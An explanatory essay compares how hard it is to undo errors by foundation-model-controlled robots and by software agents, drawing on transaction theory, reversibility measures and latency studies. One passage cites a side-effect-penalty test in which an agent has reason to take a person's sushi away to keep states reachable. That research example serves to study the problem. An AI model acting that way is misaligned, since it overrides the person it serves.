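# Why Robot Errors in the Physical World Are Harder to Undo Than Software Agent Errors

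## The argument, and the robots it concerns

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model trained on huge amounts of text, images and other data. A model that acts through digital tools such as code, files, databases, browsers and payment systems is a software agent. When the model instead chooses the goals, plans or movements of a physical machine, that machine is a foundation-model-controlled robot. In both cases, the model receives information about its surroundings, picks an action, receives the result and picks again. But their mistakes differ in how easily people can undo them. A programmer whose agent has ruined a file can usually restore the earlier version in seconds, while someone whose robot has dropped a cup has to sweep up the pieces and buy another.

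That difference is the basis for an argument that robots should have less autonomy than software agents, go through more testing and reach the public more slowly. Judging the argument requires some knowledge of how these robots work and what software agents have that robots lack.

### How a foundation model controls a robot

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a paper from Grid Robotics, follows a robot through the request "Find the red cup and bring it to the dining table." The paper divides the robot's control into three layers that run at very different speeds.

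The slowest layer, System 2, consists of a foundation model and the software around it, called a harness. System 2 interprets the request and splits it into four subtasks: locate the cup, grasp it, carry it, and place it. For each subtask, it calls a skill from the layer below and then checks the outcome. It does not run at a fixed rate, and a leading model may take several seconds to tens of seconds per decision.

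System 1 holds the skills. A single call to a grasping skill may pick out the cup in the camera image, choose a grip, plan a path for the arm and carry out the movement. Many skills are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a short instruction into movements. They update those movements roughly 5 to 200 times a second. Below them, System 0 turns targets into motor commands and keeps the body stable, at about 50 to 1,000 updates a second. It keeps a legged robot upright while System 2 is still working out where the cup might be. A separate event monitor watches the user, the body and the room, and can trigger a stop without waiting for System 2 when somebody steps into the robot's way.

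Suppose the user now changes the request to a blue cup. System 2 sends a request to stop the current grasp, but the harness must confirm that the arm has stopped before sending a conflicting command. The robot then reaches for the blue cup and the grasping skill reports success, but the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. The handle had hidden the grasp point. System 2 directs the robot to view the cup from another side and use a different grip. In this case, the error only delays the task slightly.

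Commercial robots have a similar structure. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid with the same three layers, in which System 1 sets joint targets 200 times a second and System 0 runs 1,000 times a second. Figure reports that the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, taking 61 actions without human help. Google DeepMind (2026) likewise pairs a planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, with vision-language-action models that move the body. The label "System 2" covers different things, though. Figure's top layer passes an internal string of numbers to the layer below, so *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* does not count it as a System 2, because nobody can read its decisions from outside. This matters for safety because a supervisor cannot approve a plan that nobody can read.

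*Robot-Use Agents* (Phillip Isola, 2026) describes a looser arrangement, in which general language models run in the cloud and operate a robot as one more tool, much as they operate a web browser. Until now, giving a robot AI has required substantial engineering for each type of machine. Under this arrangement, a software update that gives the model access to the robot's sensors and motors could be enough. Isola therefore expects abilities to spread much faster, though he notes that the arrangement still has the drawbacks of delays between commands and lower reliability.

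Outside narrow jobs, failed actions are still an ordinary part of such robots' work, so the means of recovering from them matter a good deal. On RoboDojo, a simulated test of 42 manipulation tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.48% of attempts when it controlled the arm directly. That beat all 40 publicly listed policies that developers had trained for robots, and a model of the previous generation had managed only 0.88%. With more guidance or different software around it, Astra reached as high as 85%. On RobotWorld, a broader test collected in the same paper, the best model reached only 19.0%. Robots do far better at narrow jobs. The company Sunday Robotics reports 99.1% success at folding laundry in homes new to the robot.

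### What a coding agent can fall back on

*Returning to Development States* (Graviet and Shah, 2026) describes a typical failure of a coding agent, a software agent that writes and repairs programs. The agent installs missing packages, reproduces a bug, edits several files and sets up a small database. Then it makes one bad edit and fails. The user can recover in several ways, which differ in what they save.

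The most familiar way to undo a software agent's error is version control. A program such as Git records successive versions of a project's files, and anyone can compare two versions or return to an earlier recorded state, which is called rollback. Git covers only the files placed under it, so rollback removes a bad edit to those files but leaves a database stored elsewhere on the machine as it is. A snapshot copies the whole machine, including databases, installed packages and running programs. Graviet and Shah compare it to a saved game. One can also start a separate branch from a snapshot and try something else there, which *Planarian* (2026), a system for managing agents' working state, calls forking.

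To see how much the difference matters, Graviet and Shah built a task that stored its progress in a database outside Git, froze it partway, and had new agents continue it. The agents solved it in none of five attempts from a clean start, none with the saved file changes, and four of five with the full snapshot.

Often, though, the best recovery is to discard the work and start over. On five other programming tasks, with equal computing budgets, fresh retries from the original state solved 17 of 25 attempts and branching from snapshots solved 6. The snapshots preserved earlier mistakes, and the new agents had to work out what the old ones had been doing. The experiment used one inexpensive model and few tasks, so the exact ratio means little. It does show that retries in software rely on an original state that is always available intact and takes almost no effort to restore. A robot has to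 return the room to its original state before it can start over.

Two other protections are in place before any damage occurs. A sandbox sets boundaries that limit what an agent's errors can affect, though it does not undo the errors. In Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the boundaries restrict which directories the agent can change and which servers it can contact. A staging environment is a copy of the live system where developers can try a change without real consequences. For example, an agent can repair a copy of an online shop that contains invented customers and orders, and the developers release the repair only after it has passed there.

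These tools already determine how much freedom people give to agents. Cline, a coding agent, saves a snapshot after every action. Its documentation says that the cost of a mistake therefore "drops to nearly zero", and recommends letting the agent work without approval of each step and reviewing the result at the end. The argument about robots is that, by the same reasoning, they should have less autonomy when their errors can't be undone.

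### How coding agents and robots compare

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* attributes the success of digital agents to four conditions that software happens to meet. The first is a native interface. A coding agent reads and writes text, as its model was built to do. But a robot looking for a cup gets a partial, noisy view of one corner of the kitchen, and no camera shows how heavy or slippery the cup is.

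The second condition is that outcomes are verifiable. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) says people can trust a coding agent to keep trying because those tests are independent of the model. A kitchen has no built-in test of whether a grasp succeeded. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how this affects a robot's chance of completing a step. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt at a step succeeds, α the chance that a checker judges an attempt correctly, and *k* the number of attempts allowed. The chance that an attempt leads to a retry is *r* = *p*(1 − α) + (1 − *p*)α, and the step ends in a real success with probability *p*α(1 − *r*^*k*)/(1 − *r*).

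If a robot runs a ten-step errand in which each step succeeds 85% of the time, and it never checks its work, it completes the errand about 20% of the time. With five attempts per step and a perfect checker, the formula gives a success rate of more than 99%. The rate drops to about 82% if the checker is right 90% of the time, and to 14% if it guesses at random, which is worse than not checking. Software comes with a nearly perfect checker with almost no extra work, but robot builders have to construct one. The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is reasonable if the cup a robot failed to pick up is still on the shelf, but not if it has fallen and broken.

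The third condition is abundant data. OpenAI trained its early programming model Codex on code from 54 million public repositories. The robot data set DROID holds about 350 hours of interaction, which 50 people took twelve months to collect. The fourth condition is an environment that developers can easily copy, reset and run in parallel. Simulation partly meets this condition for robots. Training thousands of simulated robots at once taught a four-legged robot to walk on uneven ground in about twenty minutes. But simulators do worse with soft objects, liquids and some kinds of contact, and in a real room a person or machine must tidy up after each attempt.

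The paper adds three constraints to these four weakened conditions: time, irreversibility, and a body that changes with use. The scene keeps changing while the model computes. As motors heat up and battery voltage drops under load, the same command produces a weaker or later movement. In one simulation study, disturbances to hardware and setup alone, such as the camera mounting and the gripper pads, cut the average success rate of eight models from 93.2% to 50.9% at the highest severity.

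The paper acknowledges that its software column describes coding agents in sandboxes, the most mature and most forgiving case. Agents that use live websites or operate ordinary computers face milder forms of the first two constraints, time and irreversibility. Only the changing body has no close digital counterpart. The contrast with robots is therefore greatest for an agent editing files in a sandbox and smaller for one that sends emails or moves money.

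### The argument, step by step

With these differences in view, the argument has five premises and a conclusion. Each faces an obvious objection.

1. **People can usually roll back a software agent's errors, and they cannot roll back a robot's.** Wang and colleagues hold that many physical actions are impossible to undo, so that safety has to come before the action. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *From bits to atoms*, go further and call physical actions "typically irreversible". Against this, rollback restores only what somebody recorded: Anthropic warns that the rewind function of its own coding agent, Claude Code, does not cover files changed through shell commands, let alone a message already sent.

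2. **Developers can try software in a copy of its environment, and robots have no such copy.** Yet simulators are copies of a sort, and Figure trained its balance controller entirely in simulation before moving it to real robots.

3. **Software agents can retry cheaply, and robots cannot.** The missed grasp of the blue cup suggests otherwise, since the robot simply looked again and reached again.

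4. **The physical world keeps changing while a robot's model computes.** Feng and colleagues add that physical dynamics can amplify a failure before anything corrects it. But the fast layers of the robot do not wait for the slow one, and a cup on a shelf will normally still be there in ten seconds.

5. **Physical errors can injure people.** Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, treat this as the main contrast with digital systems, whose failures do not lead so directly to bodily harm. A light, slow robot may be unable to hurt anyone badly, however, while a software agent with access to a hospital's records could.

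6. **Therefore robots need less autonomy, more testing and slower deployment than software agents.** Even if all five premises hold on average, the conclusion may not hold for every robot, because a machine that folds towels could pose less risk than an agent with control of a company's bank account.

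## What counts as undoing an action

Premise 1 is that people can usually roll back a software agent's errors but cannot roll back a robot's. Rollback is only one kind of undoing. It is a form of restoration, which returns something to exactly how it was before the mistake, as when a programmer returns a file to yesterday's version. Another kind is compensation, a later action that makes up for an effect without erasing it. When a shop refunds a wrong charge, for example, both the charge and the refund stay on the customer's bank statement. An effect is irreversible when nobody can restore the earlier state or compensate for the change without unacceptable expense or effort.

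Database engineers drew these distinctions decades ago, because their programs paid out cash and ordered shipments as well as keeping records.

### What a database can take back

When a bank moves money between two accounts, a crash between the debit and the credit would make the money disappear. Databases therefore group such steps into a transaction. If every step succeeds, the transaction commits and its effects become permanent. Otherwise, it aborts, and the database undoes any changes the transaction made.

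*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) sorts actions by whether a system needs to undo them and whether it can. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing. Protected actions, such as changing a database record, can and must be undone if the transaction aborts. Real actions cannot be undone, and Gray's examples include operating cash dispensers and airplane wings. A pilot can move a wing flap back, but cannot change the path the plane flew in the meantime.

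The system logs the old and new values for each protected action. To abort, it reads the log backwards and restores the old values. Gray compares the log to the string that Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth, which let him retrace his steps but did not reverse his killing of the Minotaur.

A real action leaves no old value to put back, so the system postpones it until the transaction commits. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues describe the same difficulty in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, which covers networks of programs that recover from crashes by returning to a saved state. Suppose a cash machine pays a customer, crashes, and restarts from a state saved before the payment. Its records now include money it has already paid out. The output commit problem is the need to make sure, before a system releases anything to the outside world, that no later recovery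 will require taking it back.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to AI agents. The Cordon system lets an agent change a shadow copy of local files, and holds messages and other outside effects in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. In 45 risky test workflows, ordinary execution let a policy violation through every time, methods adapted from existing defenses stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45 before release. Discarding the local changes took about four milliseconds.

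Postponing actions is much less useful to a robot than to a software agent. An agent can write a whole email, have somebody check it, and then send it. A robot can also delay a movement while a person or a simulator checks the plan, but its later steps usually depend on the physical results of earlier ones. For example, it finds out whether the lid of a jar is stuck by turning the lid. The robot therefore cannot leave all its physical actions until the end of the task.

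### Compensation, and its limits

Gray notes that after a transaction commits, only further transactions can alter its effects. If an employer underpays someone, the remedy is a second payment. In *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, Colombo and Pace distinguish this kind of remedy, called compensation, from rollback, which leaves no evidence of the original action or its reversal. When a bank compensates for a transfer, the account history shows money going out and coming back, even if the bank charges no fee.

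Their main example is an online bookshop. The shop checks that a book is in stock, then packs it and charges the customer at the same time, and finally books a courier. Each step has a matching compensation. If the courier booking fails, the shop unpacks the book and refunds the customer, then raises the stock count and sends an apology. Garcia-Molina and Salem gave this arrangement its usual name in their 1987 paper "Sagas". A saga is a long transaction made up of smaller ones that commit separately, and if one fails, the compensations run for those already completed.

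Sagas fit robots better than rollback does, because compensation doesn't have to erase what happened. Packing a book is a physical action, and unpacking it is an adequate remedy. A robot that spills a glass of water can wipe the table and refill the glass. But compensation can itself fail. When it does in Colombo and Pace's bookshop example, the system notifies a human operator, and Gray suggested sending a person the message "Help, I can't handle this". A robot that has broken a glass and cannot pick up the shards can also call a person as a last resort.

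*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) applies the scheme to AI agents. It classes actions as idempotent (in its usage, leaving the world unchanged), reversible, compensable or irreversible, and counts an action as irreversible if compensating for it would take a prohibitive amount of resources. Irreversibility is therefore partly a judgment about how much is too much, and people can reasonably disagree about it. The paper also shows that once an agent has taken a compensable action that turns out to be wrong, no improvement in its planning can avoid the burden of compensation. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but the result is useful because it means that a smarter model, though it can make fewer mistakes, cannot make a given mistake easier to undo.

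An agent's knowledge is separate from the state of the world. Anyone can delete the last ten minutes from a model's working text. If the model controls a robot that dropped a cup during that time, the deletion would remove its record of the drop but leave the pieces on the floor.

### Three requirements for exact restoration

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) offer a three-part test for whether an individual action can be exactly undone. First, a full record of the prior state must exist, either in a version history or in a copy made beforehand. Second, whoever is acting must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. Third, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log that lists every change may meet the first requirement without meeting the other two. Deleting a public post a minute after it appeared fails the third,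 because some people may have read it.

Waghmare and Sufi use these requirements in a five-class scale. They applied it to 536 tools (functions an agent can call) on 20 servers that follow a common standard for connecting agents to other software.

| Class | When it applies | Example | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Reading from a database | 333 (62.1%) |
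| R1, restorable | The action meets all three requirements | Recording a set of changes in Git | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Creating a database table | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Sending content to an outsider | 115 (21.5%) |

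These counts raise doubts about premise 1. Of the 203 tools that change something, only 31 (15%) are in the class that allows exact restoration, and 115 (57%) are in the irreversible class. If software errors are usually easy to roll back, it cannot be because most tools have an undo function.

The figures are only a rough guide because they count tools rather than uses, and a coding agent may edit files hundreds of times for every message it sends. Each tool is also classed by its broadest effect, which can make some actions look harder to undo than they are. For example, the general tool for changing database records is in R4, but Waghmare and Sufi could restore the records when they saved the old values first.

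The labels are also uncertain. Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, but only 75 of the ratings matched the registry. An AI system had proposed most of these ratings, which Sufi then approved in batches. Of the ratings that differed, 67 were more pessimistic than the registry's and six were less so. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry lists as restorable, but Sufi gave that rating to only two tools. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could carry out the recovery.

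An action's class can also depend on circumstances that are not clear from its name. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved writing and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost text from a richer editor.

Waghmare and Sufi put all changes to physical state in R3, which is too coarse for robots. A robot can often put back a cup it has moved without a person's help, an outside process or much effort. Burning a family's only photograph of a grandparent is closer to R4.

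### When restoration erases later work

Undoing an action from a perfect record can still destroy later work. Suppose an agent makes a bad edit to one paragraph of a shared file, and a colleague then improves another paragraph. Waghmare and Sufi tested this case with four versions of a file. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed the mistake every time, but it also destroyed the colleague's work. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the bad edit. When both edits fell on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

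The same problem occurred with databases and Git. An agent created a table, somebody else added a row to it, and deleting the table to undo this also erased the row. The database then matched its original state, so a check that compared the two would have reported success. In Git, a colleague committed work after the agent did, and the standard command for undoing the latest commit removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a recovery has to pass two checks: the mistake is gone, and legitimate later changes are still there.

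Gray had seen the problem in 1981 and proposed a partial solution for numbers. Suppose a program wrongly adds $50 to an account that holds $100, and the customer then deposits $20. Restoring the old balance of $100 would erase the deposit. If the log records the change rather than the old balance, the system can subtract $50 and get the correct balance of $120. Gray added that nobody knew how far this method would generalize.

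Messages between programs make recovery harder still. Elnozahy and colleagues describe how, when a program returns to its state before sending a message, the receiving program must also return to its state before the message arrived. That can force a third program back, and in the worst case every program returns to its starting point. A person who has read a message and acted on it cannot be returned to an earlier state, so restoration requires that no outsider has been involved.

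The same conflict arises in a home. Imagine that a robot puts the dishes into the wrong cupboards at nine o'clock and the family sets the table at noon. Returning every object to its recorded position would correct the cupboards but also clear the table. To avoid this, the robot would need to know which changes were its own mistakes.

### Reversibility as a way back

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, call an action reversible if some sequence of actions leads back to the state before it. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) gives a strict version of this definition. An action is uniformly reversible over a set of states *S* if the same sequence can be carried out after it, and restores the original state, for every state in *S* where the action is possible.

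Opening a closed drawer is uniformly reversible because closing it always restores the earlier state. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is not uniformly reversible, since undoing it depends on the earlier setting. The record requirement reflects the fact that someone who knows that setting can still reverse the change.

This definition assumes that each action has only one possible result. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) covers actions with several possible outcomes. An action is weakly reversible if, after every possible outcome, some path may lead back. It is strongly reversible if a plan guarantees the return, assuming that repeated attempts eventually produce each possible result. The paper also defines reversibility within a budget *k*, which means that the cost of return is no higher than *k*. For weak reversibility,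 that is the cost of the cheapest successful path from the least favorable outcome. For strong reversibility, it is the highest cost that the plan could incur.

Their example is a shopping agent for which every step costs 1 unit, except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. Putting an item in the cart is strongly reversible within a budget of 1, because a single step leads back from either outcome. After placing an order, the agent can cancel if the item has not shipped, then search again and put the item back in the cart, for a total cost of 3. If the item has shipped, having to return it raises the total to 12. Because the item may sell out each time the agent tries to put it back in the cart, the agent may have to search and try again any number of times. The agent is guaranteed in principle to get the item back in the cart, but the worst-case cost has no upper limit.

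By these definitions, almost everything a robot does is irreversible, including many actions that nobody would worry about. When a robot lifts a cup, for example, it may hold the cup, drop it intact, or break it. No sequence of actions restores a broken cup, so lifting a cup is not even weakly reversible. This is true even if the cup breaks only once in a million attempts, because the model contains no probabilities.

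Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give a graded measure of reachability in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a paper on reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The reachability of state *y* from state *x* is *R*(*x*; *y*) = max E[γ^*N*], where *N* is the number of steps from *x* to *y*, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, E is the average over possible outcomes, and the maximum is over all ways of behaving. For undoing an action, *y* is the state before the action and *x* the state after it. When γ equals 1, *R* is the best achievable probability of ever getting back. When γ is smaller, *R* also falls the longer the return takes. For example, if a robot has a 90% chance of getting back in ten steps and otherwise never does, then with γ = 0.99 the reachability is 0.9 × 0.99^10, or about 0.81.

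One could then penalize an action by 1 − *R*, the unreachability of the state that would have existed without it. But an agent that breaks one vase has already incurred the maximum penalty of 1, and incurs no more for breaking another ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues therefore consider every state that the agent could have reached. If *b* is the baseline state, in which the agent did nothing, and *c* is the current state, relative reachability is

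(1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*b*; *s*) − *R*(*c*; *s*), 0),

where the sum runs over all states *s* in the set *S*. The formula gives the average loss of access to possible states. Take a room with five vases, each either intact or broken, which makes 32 possible states. An agent that can break vases but not mend them can reach all 32 at the start. Breaking one vase cuts off 16 of them, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking all five gives about 0.97.

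The penalty now grows with the damage, though not in proportion to it. It gives every state equal weight, so breaking an antique vase is penalized as much as breaking a jam jar. Krakovna and colleagues also discuss a measure based on what an agent could still achieve under many different goals. This is closer to measuring value, but someone still has to choose the goals.

The choice of baseline, the state against which the agent's effects are compared, also matters. In one test environment, a person is about to eat a dish of sushi from a conveyor belt. An agent that must keep the starting state reachable has a reason to take the sushi away, because eating it is irreversible. The agent no longer has that reason if the baseline is a world in which it did nothing. Some tasks also require irreversible actions, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, so the agent's reward for the task must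 be able to outweigh the penalty.

All of these measures need information about how to reverse an action, which can come from a person or from experience. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) have a person write down how each software tool's actions can be reversed and what is lost in doing so. Their program then scores a sequence of actions by its least reversible step, so a single irreversible step reduces the score to zero. *Learning to Undo* (2025) instead continually estimates reversibility from a learning agent's own experience and pairs this estimate with an explicit rollback step. Some robots similarly learn how to reset their workspace. Learning from experience is risky with valuable objects, though, because a robot that learns only this way must break porcelain to find out that the damage is irreversible.

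### Physical cases

*Do-Undo Bench* (Mahajan, Kadambi and colleagues, 2025) tests image-generating models on everyday kitchen actions that have a physical inverse. It pairs picking something up with putting it down, opening with closing, and turning on with turning off. Cutting paper is its example of an action that typically has no inverse. The three requirements for restoration help explain such differences. In the table, an outsider is anyone the change has already affected.

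| Case | Full record of the prior state? | Can the robot write it back? | No outsider affected? | Best available undoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved cup | Yes, to within camera accuracy | Yes | Yes, unless somebody has looked for it | Restoration |
| Spilled water | Roughly | No | Yes, if nobody has slipped | Compensation: wipe up and refill |
| Cut vegetable | Outer shape only | No | Yes | Compensation: use another |
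| Broken heirloom | Outer shape, if photographed | No | No, the owner has lost it | None that is adequate; glue restores only the shape |
| Scratched floor | Rarely | No, it needs a skilled person | Usually | Compensation: sand and varnish |
| Injured hand | No | No | No, a person has been in pain | Treatment and healing, sometimes incomplete |

Only the moved cup meets the write-back requirement, so a record of the earlier state is of little help on its own. A robot could scan a carrot in perfect detail before slicing it, but the scan would not help it rejoin the slices.

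This is the main reason nobody can take a snapshot of matter the way one can of a computer. A computer's state is a finite list of values that a machine can read without disturbing them, and engineers built each memory cell so that it can return to any earlier value. In a kitchen, cameras record only surfaces, and finding out exactly what is inside an object often means cutting it open. Even with a complete record, no device could put every part of a broken plate back where it was. Gray noticed a similar problem with databases that keep every old value together with its time. Such a database can easily show what a company's books looked like at the end of the year, but Gray found it unclear how to treat the control rods of a nuclear reactor as a series of versions.

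Some objects, such as a teapot that someone's grandmother used, also matter because of their history. Even a flawless replica cannot fully replace them the way a copy can replace a lost file.

Physical restoration is still sometimes possible, because exactness always depends on what people decide to measure. Waghmare and Sufi count a database as restored when its tables and rows match, even if the file on the disk is arranged differently. Similarly, a cup is back in its place if it stands within a centimeter of where it was. People don't care that the air in the room has moved or that the cup has a new fingerprint.

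Both halves of Premise 1 therefore need correcting. Robots can restore some things, mainly the positions of intact objects and the settings of devices. Software agents can restore only states that somebody recorded, that they have the authority to rewrite, and that no outsider has acted on. Software's advantage is that recording a state and writing it back is easy and often automatic, but this doesn't help once a message has reached its reader or a payment has settled. Robots face the same limit once an outsider has acted on what they did.

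### Irreversible is not the same as severe

Whether an action can be undone is different from how much harm it does. Nobody can realistically put back a crumb that a robot has vacuumed up, but the owner wanted it gone. A cleaning robot that washes a child's chalk drawing off the patio has destroyed something that nobody can restore or replace, though the child may forget it by dinner. If a robot knocks a pipe loose and floods the ground floor, builders may be able to repair the damage completely, but somebody has to pay for the work and the family could spend months in a hotel.

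Waghmare and Sufi keep their classes separate from severity because a compensable action can cause serious harm before the compensation arrives. Kang and colleagues also say that their score does not measure an action's overall safety. Reversibility describes what people can recover after an error and how difficult or expensive the recovery is. Severity also includes harm that occurs before recovery, such as the pain of a broken wrist that later heals fully.

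Feng and colleagues describe physical actions as "typically irreversible." This is true in a strict sense that matters little, because even slicing bread and wiping a table are irreversible. A robot's errors call for special caution only if they leave a serious loss after people have done everything they reasonably can to repair the damage. How often a robot makes such errors depends on its strength, surroundings and task.

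## Acting in a world that does not pause

In a simulated home, a robot controlled by GPT-6 Astra watched an egg fry and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. The burner stayed on during the eight seconds the decision took, and by the time the robot turned it off, about 90 seconds after the egg had set, the egg was charred. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a report by SenseNova and a joint research team, attributes the failure to observations that go out of date while the model thinks.

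The physical world keeps changing while a robot's model computes (premise 4), so a correct decision can be wrong by the time the robot carries it out. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* measures this problem by observation age, the time between the sensors capturing a scene and the resulting action taking effect. It includes delays in sensing, communication and movement as well as the model's computation time. A coding agent's observations age too, but a file in its sandbox usually doesn't change between the agent reading it and writing to it.

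### Stopping distance

Delay is most obviously dangerous when the robot itself is moving. If a robot travels at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and then brakes with deceleration *a*, it stops after a distance of

*d* = *v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*a*).

A robot's stopping distance is the distance it covers before it reacts plus the distance it covers while braking. If a mobile robot moves at 1 m/s, a slow walking pace, and brakes at 2 m/s², braking takes 0.25 m. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the robot stops after 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55 m. With a reaction time of 10 seconds, it stops after 10.25 m, which is longer than most rooms. Brakes twice as strong would shorten either distance by only 0.125 m.

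The formula can also be solved for the maximum speed at which the robot can stop within one meter.

| Reaction time | Stopping distance at 1 m/s | Highest speed that allows a stop within 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 0.55 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 1 s | 1.25 m | 0.83 m/s |
| 10 s | 10.25 m | 0.10 m/s |
| 40 s | 40.25 m | 0.025 m/s |

These figures are for a stationary obstacle. A person walking towards the robot at 1 m/s covers another 10 m during a ten-second delay.

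A sensible designer would leave braking to the fast event monitor described earlier, not to a model that needs ten seconds, although stopping safely can also be difficult. The longer reaction times show why a robot needs such a monitor. They also apply to any danger the monitor fails to recognize, because the robot must then wait for the model to respond.

### How long the models take

The longest decision time that *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports for a leading model is about forty seconds, from the Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). The team called Astra 250 times to make a simulated humanoid walk for 30 seconds. Each call took 39.86 seconds on average, for a total of about two and three-quarter hours. The simulator paused the physics during every call, so the robot never had to keep its balance while it waited. Astra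 was faster in other tests, taking 18.56 seconds per call when controlling an arm in *Astranomy*, another 2026 study, and 7.7 seconds when steering through a simulated city. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

Manipulation tests show a similar imbalance. RoboDojo's standard limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of commanded motion, depending on the task. The SenseNova team found that Astra's computation took 55 minutes on average, about 43 times the longest limit. When the team allowed up to ten times the usual number of steps, Astra's success rate roughly tripled because it could detect failed actions and retry them, but episodes averaged more than three hours. The simulator pauses while Astra computes, so the delay only uses more money and computing power.

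The team therefore limited trials on real robots by time instead of steps, usually to 60 minutes each. A Unitree G1 humanoid spent about 90% of each run deliberating, and a single manipulation trial took more than an hour.

### Paused and live tests

*RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared how eight models guided a robot through simulated cities when the simulation paused for each decision and when it kept running. The 36 routes included pedestrians, vehicles, slippery patches and traffic signals. At each step, the model received a camera image and chose one of 16 actions, such as moving two meters forward, turning or waiting.

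On the most crowded routes, the models reached the destination about equally often in the paused city (91.3% of the time) and the live one (94.1%). But the share of trips without any collision, hazard or traffic violation fell from 19.8% in the paused city to 0.7% in the live one, and collisions rose from 3.3 to 40.7 per trip. Arrival rates alone would not have shown this difference. The paused test also poorly predicted which model would be safest in the live city. Inkling had the fewest collisions in the paused city and Fable had the fewest in the live one, while Grok went from relatively few to the most.

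About 84% of the live collisions happened while the model was deciding. Each move ended before the next decision began, so in most of these cases someone or something apparently ran into a stationary robot. Real pedestrians would probably walk around it, so forty collisions per trip is a poor estimate for a real street. Collisions while the robot was moving are better evidence of outdated decisions, and these also rose, from 3.3 to 6.4 per trip.

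The RT-Safe result also calls for caution because the instructions for the live version encouraged shorter moves, so the clock was not the only difference between the tests. In addition, the robot lacked the fast controller that a well-designed robot would have to override the model's choice. RT-Safe therefore measures the danger of leaving a slow model in sole charge. The effect was smaller in *Embodied First Exam*, where *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that Astra solved 23 of 54 changing tasks when the simulation paused and 17 when it did not.

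When Xu and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort above the default, collisions during movement fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per trip, which suggests somewhat better decisions. But collisions while the models were deciding rose from 34.3 to 56.1, and the total rose from 40.7 to 62.0. For example, going from medium to higher effort increased Fable's response time from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds, while its progress per decision grew only from 1.69 to 1.88 meters.

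In a paused world, extra deliberation does not have this drawback. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites Google DeepMind's work on Gemini Robotics 1.5 as evidence that deliberation helps in that setting, though the gain can be small. In *Astranomy*, raising Astra's effort from medium to extra-high improved its success rate from 72.7% to 74.5% but made it 2.6 times slower. The paper concludes that developers should aim for the best decision possible within a fixed deadline. In coding, by contrast, an agent can usually think for another minute without making its answer less useful.

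The number of decisions a model makes also matters. Across the eight models, average response time accounted for 78% of the variation in collisions, and response time multiplied by the number of decisions accounted for 93%. Inkling was slow, but it took long moves and so decided less often, which kept its collisions close to those of much faster models. Training can also reduce collisions. Xu and colleagues trained a small model on examples from a planner that could see the whole simulation, and then on its own attempts. With a fixed delay of three seconds per decision, the untrained model had 17.8 collisions per 100 meters and the trained one had 2.0. The final test covered only 16 routes, each run twice, but it shows that a robot can learn to act more safely without reacting faster.

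### What a faster layer can and cannot do

People handle most physical deadlines without thinking. When an object starts to slip from someone's fingers, their grip begins to tighten after about 74 milliseconds, and the reflexes that prevent a fall begin 60 to 140 milliseconds after a trip. Engineers copy this arrangement in robots by assigning urgent corrections to fast controllers.

Another method hides the delay of the model that produces the movements. Many such models output a short series of movements at a time, called an action chunk. In real-time chunking, which Black and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that this tolerates delays of more than 300 milliseconds. At 50 movements a second, 300 milliseconds is 15 movements, but ten seconds is 500. The robot would have to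 carry out most of those based on an old image, so chunking cannot simply be extended to a slow planning model.

The planning model can instead give instructions that stay valid as the scene changes. If somebody nudges the cup, the robot can still follow "Place the cup on the shelf" because the fast layer can find the cup again, but a list of joint angles would no longer be right.

Fast layers protect against dangers that designers can describe in advance, such as contact, excessive force or loss of balance. A simple monitor can detect a person in the robot's path, but recognizing that an egg is done takes some understanding of cooking, so these layers would not have saved the egg. Delay is still a hazard when only the slow model can recognize that something is going wrong. In another run in the same simulated home, the robot kept pushing a tap handle that it should have turned, and the sink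 overflowed while it tried.

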